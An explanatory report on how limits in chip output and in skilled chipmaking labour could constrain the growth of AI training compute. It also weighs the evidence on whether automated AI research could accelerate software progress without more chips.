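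### Why training runs can grow faster than chip supply

The compute used in the largest training runs can keep growing at the same rate for a while after growth in chip output slows. A company can buy a larger share of the world's chips, devote a larger share of its own chips to one training run, or let the run last longer.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger supercomputers. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models grows fivefold a year, while the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grows 2.3-fold. At those rates, the largest training run's share of the total stock would grow almost 50-fold in five years.

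The largest data centre could still hold a larger share of the AI chips sold. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months for the chips sold each quarter. In June 2025, the largest data centre had computing power equal to that of 300,000 H100 chips, less than 5 per cent of what chip designers had sold by the end of 2024.

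The limit for companies is closer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year, from roughly 100,000 H100e in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. A company's share after n years is

starting share × (company's growth ÷ world growth)ⁿ

Suppose the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's stock of AI compute and quadruple their own compute every year. If the world's stock triples every year, they would have about 80 per cent of it after five years. If the stock follows the packaging projection instead, they would need more than all of it by the end of 2028. Slower chip supply would therefore affect the leading companies sooner than the difference in growth rates might suggest.

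Their latest spending suggests that they were still gaining share in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power, especially since rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30 per cent that year. Still, both rates were higher than the 2.5-fold growth in the compute sold each quarter.

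Once these companies can't take more chips from others, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that for their compute to keep growing fourfold a year, world spending on AI hardware would have to more than double every year. Suppliers would also have to hire and train people fast enough to turn that money into chips.

### Early signs of a labour limit

Chip output itself would be a late sign, because it reflects decisions made years before. Some other measures should react sooner.

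| Measure | What would suggest a labour limit | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training at Zeiss and ASML | Fewer trainees than the planned growth in scanners requires | No public figures |
| Vacancies in Taiwan | Openings per job seeker keep rising, especially at suppliers | More than two in the industry, up to twelve in factory construction |
| Ordinary pay | Raises for experienced staff speed up, even when profits don't | TSMC's average raise for 2026 was 3 to 5 per cent |
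| Tool installation | Machines arrive on time but start production late | TSMC's second Arizona fab is slightly ahead of its revised schedule |
| Ramps | New fabs take longer than two years to reach full output | TSMC still expects one to two years |

Precision opticians take years to train, so the number of trainees would give the earliest warning of a shortage. ASML and Zeiss could greatly improve forecasts to 2030 by publishing that number. Vacancies are easier to track, but they rise in any boom. In 2026 they are the only measure in the table that clearly points to a shortage.

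Delays in installing machines and ramping up production would be stronger evidence of a shortage of skilled workers, as long as forecasters can rule out other causes, such as slow permits or a difficult new process. If several fabs had their machines, permits and orders but still opened late, such a shortage would be the most likely explanation.

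## How fast can AI capabilities grow if chip output is limited?

A chip shortage would probably slow the growth of AI capabilities, but not necessarily as much as it slows the growth of compute, because developers also find better algorithms that get more capability out of the same chips. The effect of a shortage depends on whether researchers can keep finding these algorithms without running ever larger experiments. There is little evidence on this, and the main attempt to measure it produced two opposite answers.

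### More capability from the same chips

Researchers combine the two sources of progress in a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If algorithmic efficiency doubles, developers can train an equally capable model with half the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that efficiency has grown about threefold a year for pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Estimates for all training phases combined range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year.

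Capability seems to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute grows tenfold. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, a tenfold increase adds about 15 points. That is roughly the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8.

If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows about tenfold and the index rises by 15 points a year. If scarce chips cut compute growth to twofold a year and efficiency still grows threefold, effective compute grows sixfold and the index rises by about 12 points. Compute growth, measured in doublings per year, slows by about 40 per cent, but capability growth slows by only 20 per cent. However, if better algorithms require more compute, efficiency growth would slow too, and capability growth could slow by the full 40 per cent.

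### Three feedback loops

AI could also speed up its own development in several ways, some of which depend much more than others on the people who make chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data that produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more fabs and more chips.

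| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to fit new technology into fabs and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | All work in building and running fabs, including mining the materials | Years to build fabs | 80% | 10⁵ times |

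The percentages are Forethought's very rough estimates for each loop alone, ignoring obstacles such as regulation. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent if the software and chip technology loops run together, and at 90 per cent if all three do.

A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because the next round then has more than twice the inputs. For chip technology, Forethought reports about five doublings of computing power per dollar for every doubling of research. This fits the finding by Bloom and his colleagues that steady progress in chips took ever more researchers. They found that the number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about four doublings, while transistor density doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of research therefore still yielded roughly five doublings of density.

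The last column shows how much each loop could multiply effective compute before it meets physical limits. The software figure is the most speculative. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match the best human experts will take 10²⁹ operations to train. A human brain learns with roughly 10²⁴, so matching its efficiency would be a 100,000-fold gain, and Forethought guesses that software could then become another ten million times more efficient. Chip technology could improve about 100-fold with methods like today's, and the rest of the estimated gain would require chips that use close to the minimum energy physics allows for ordinary computation. The chip production figure is based on using only energy from Earth. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would multiply it by another billion.

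Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because AI companies can record their own work as training data and test the results on a computer. It expects chip research to follow later, because much of it relies on specialists outside the AI companies who pass their knowledge from master to apprentice, and because its experiments happen in the physical world. It expects chip production to come last, because that needs advanced robots as well as AI that can do a very wide range of jobs.

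A shortage of skilled people in chipmaking slows the production loop most. Until robots can weld gas pipes, repair etchers and polish mirrors, people have to do this work, however good AI's plans are. The chip technology loop needs fewer people, but TSMC still takes one to two years to ramp up a new process. Forethought's estimate of "many months" therefore fits a new chip design better than a new process. Forethought notes that fabs can often print a new Nvidia design without delay, while an improvement by ASML can't be used until someone builds and installs the machine. The software loop hardly needs chipmakers, since it can run on chips that AI companies already own.

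### The case that experiments need chips

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that automating AI research could greatly speed up AI progress through software alone. The main objection is that researchers must test ideas to learn which ones work, and tests take compute. Good ideas also get harder to find, so each further advance takes more tests. With a fixed stock of chips, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

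Researchers at Epoch AI expressed this objection with the same kind of production function that describes workers and machines in a fab. Here the inputs are research labour and compute, and the output is the speed of software progress. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, speed has a ceiling even with unlimited labour:

maximum speed = (1 ÷ compute's share)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Tom Davidson calculates this ceiling in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), assuming that compute's share is one half.

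| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Epoch AI took an elasticity of 0.7 from research on American manufacturing and concluded that software progress would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. That conclusion depends on compute's share of costs as well as on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.71, the ceiling is about 3 times today's speed if compute's share is two thirds and 16 times if it is one third. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounted for the rest, the lower ceiling would apply.

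### Davidson's replies

Davidson gives several reasons to think that compute limits AI research less than machines limit a factory:

- Economists usually measure what happens when the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times.
- Their figures cover having more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.
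- Over longer periods firms reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of the elasticity come out higher. Fast AI researchers might reorganise within weeks.
- When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability.

Sceptics can answer the last point by saying that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Davidson's best argument is his reply that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. The leading labs also increased their staff two- to threefold a year for part of that period, which may have made up for having fewer experiments. If so, people can replace experiments to some extent.

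He has weaker support for his belief that a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible, because he bases it mainly on conversations with AI researchers and his own list of things that AI could do better. He settles on an elasticity of between 0.83 and 1 and says the exact value matters little until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But by his own formula, it already matters when labour has grown a thousandfold, because progress would then be 32 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 and only 10 times as fast at 0.83.

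Davidson puts the chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year at 10 to 40 per cent.

### Two measurements that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, and the size of that response gives the elasticity.

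One of the two versions of the calculation counts raw compute, treating a given number of operations as equally useful to a researcher in 2014 and 2024. In this version, each 1 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6 per cent more research compute per employee. An elasticity of 2.6 means labour can easily substitute for compute, so a fixed stock of chips would not stop AI researchers from speeding up progress.

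The other counts frontier experiments, meaning how many training runs the size of its leading model a company could do with its research compute. Compute got cheaper, but models grew so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. Companies still kept buying experiments instead of relying more on people. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

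The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu therefore assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so the low elasticity depends heavily on the assumption. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, made by Epoch AI, in which 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

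The raw-compute version has better data, but it assumes that model size doesn't matter. That is doubtful, because allowing for model size changed the answer. Its estimate also falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. That is below 1, but on Davidson's assumptions it would still allow software progress about 300 times as fast as today's. Neither version's estimate is strong enough to settle the dispute.

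### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Chips could limit software progress in another way. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested which inventions had made language models more efficient. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most reduced the compute needed by less than half, and the combined gain from all the improvements they tested was less than tenfold. An earlier study had estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

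Much of the difference may come from changes that help large models more than small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments it was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low standard of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the largest models of 2023 and could explain an efficiency gain of about 3,400-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale, accounted for 88 per cent of the doublings in that gain.

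If future improvements are similar, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress in two ways. Developers would get less from their existing algorithms, and they might overlook better ones because the benefits don't show up in small experiments. This is a problem for Davidson's suggestion that researchers could learn what they need from smaller tests. Gundlach and colleagues list semiconductor supply chains among the limits that could slow progress this way.

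Their largest test models had under 30 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers a very wide range. They also didn't study reinforcement learning or most improvements in data. Past progress may also have favoured large models because developers expected more compute every year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers facing a lasting shortage would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on few chips.

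### Is AI research already accelerating itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if compute and the number of human researchers stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it requires that

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The last term is 6.5, the number of index points a model gains when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which means each extra point on the capabilities index would have to make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

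Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point of model improvement. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. The benefit was close to zero in early 2025, and the company's models had improved by 16 points since then. A gain of 9 per cent per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold over the same period.

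Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers don't speed up research in proportion if they still have to wait for experiments. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR reported a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point. But the threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent. The evidence best supports their conclusion that the loop isn't yet strong enough, but the margin is small.

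The gain per point is also likely to rise as AI improves. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. However, when METR let AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human experts kept finding improvements.

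Faster AI research would still need chips, because the AI systems doing the research run on them. A company that gives more chips to these systems has fewer for experiments and customers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human thinking in research, but it doesn't resolve this tradeoff because it explicitly leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments.

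### Two scenarios with the same chips

Two simple scenarios show how much depends on this dispute. In both, a leading developer's compute doubles every year for three years. The world's stock grows at close to that rate in the earlier projection where the supply of skilled chipmaking staff lags behind that of machines and the staff can't easily be replaced. Without a shortage, compute would grow 3.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so one year of normal progress means a roughly tenfold rise in effective compute.

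In the strong-dependence scenario, algorithms improve only as fast as compute allows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes this. If the growth rate of compute falls by 42 per cent, so does the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, from threefold to 1.9-fold a year. The assumption rules out a software-only acceleration, because AI researchers can't speed up progress when compute limits the experiments they can run.

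In the weak-dependence scenario, efficiency keeps tripling every year regardless of chip output. At the start of the third year, AI takes over all AI research and makes software progress eight times as fast. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives eight as its median estimate, within a range of 2 to 32. For simplicity, the speed then stays constant, so efficiency grows by 3⁸, or about 6,600-fold, in that year.

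| | Strong dependence | Weak dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute after three years | 8 times | 8 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency after two years | 3.6 times | 9 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency after three years | 6.8 times | 59,000 times |
| Effective compute after three years | 54 times | 470,000 times |
| Years of normal progress in total | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Years of normal progress in the third year alone | 0.6 | 4.1 |

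With the same chips, capability advances more than three times as far if software doesn't depend on compute. The weak-dependence result relies heavily on the eightfold speed-up. With a twofold speed-up, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, the three years would bring only 2.8 years of normal progress, slightly less than the 3 years of progress a developer would make with normal chip supply and no speed-up from AI.

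The amount of progress lost to the shortage also differs between the scenarios. If compute had kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the developer would have had 36 times its original compute instead of 8 times. In the strong-dependence scenario, the developer loses 1.3 years of normal progress out of 3. In the weak-dependence scenario, it loses about 0.7 years out of more than 6, even if better chip supply doesn't bring forward the moment when AI takes over research.

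With better chip supply, AI would probably take over research sooner. In the weak-dependence scenario, the developer has 36 times its original effective compute when this happens. With normal chip supply, it would reach that level after about 19 months instead of 24. In the strong-dependence scenario, it reaches that level only after 32 months. Slow chipmaking can thus delay a rapid advance by some months, even if it hardly slows the advance once it starts.

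### How much warning there would be

If progress in AI software depends strongly on compute, outsiders would have years of warning before capabilities grew quickly. A developer would first need many more chips, and chip output depends on fabs and machines that companies ordered years before. Outsiders could therefore use orders, building sites and deliveries to estimate roughly how fast capabilities could grow. Large advances would also come later. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending plans to forecast the length of tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. They expected AI to reach 50 per cent reliability on month-long software tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute kept growing at its past rate. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay was seven years.

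If software progress depends only weakly on compute, chip figures would give almost no warning of an advance, because it would happen on chips that were already running. New models could follow one another every few months. In the third year of the weak-dependence scenario, the developer makes a year's normal progress every three months, so governments would have three months to respond to changes that used to take a year. Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that AI able to automate all AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and a chance of about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. They hold compute constant, but they set the elasticity of substitution at exactly 1, and its value is the point in dispute.

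The best warning would then come from inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they spend on experiments and on running AI researchers, and how much of their technical progress comes from AI. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster their work would advance with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Even rough answers would help outsiders judge whether chip supply still determines how fast AI capabilities grow.

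AI may also improve at easily checked work, such as coding and mathematics, well before it improves as much elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would give other parts of the economy some extra time, though not necessarily those exposed to AI that writes software well.

Forethought also describes a path between the two scenarios, in which software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand, then slows down until better and more plentiful chips arrive. The people who build fabs and scanners would have little influence on this first surge, but they would largely determine how long it took for the next one to start.
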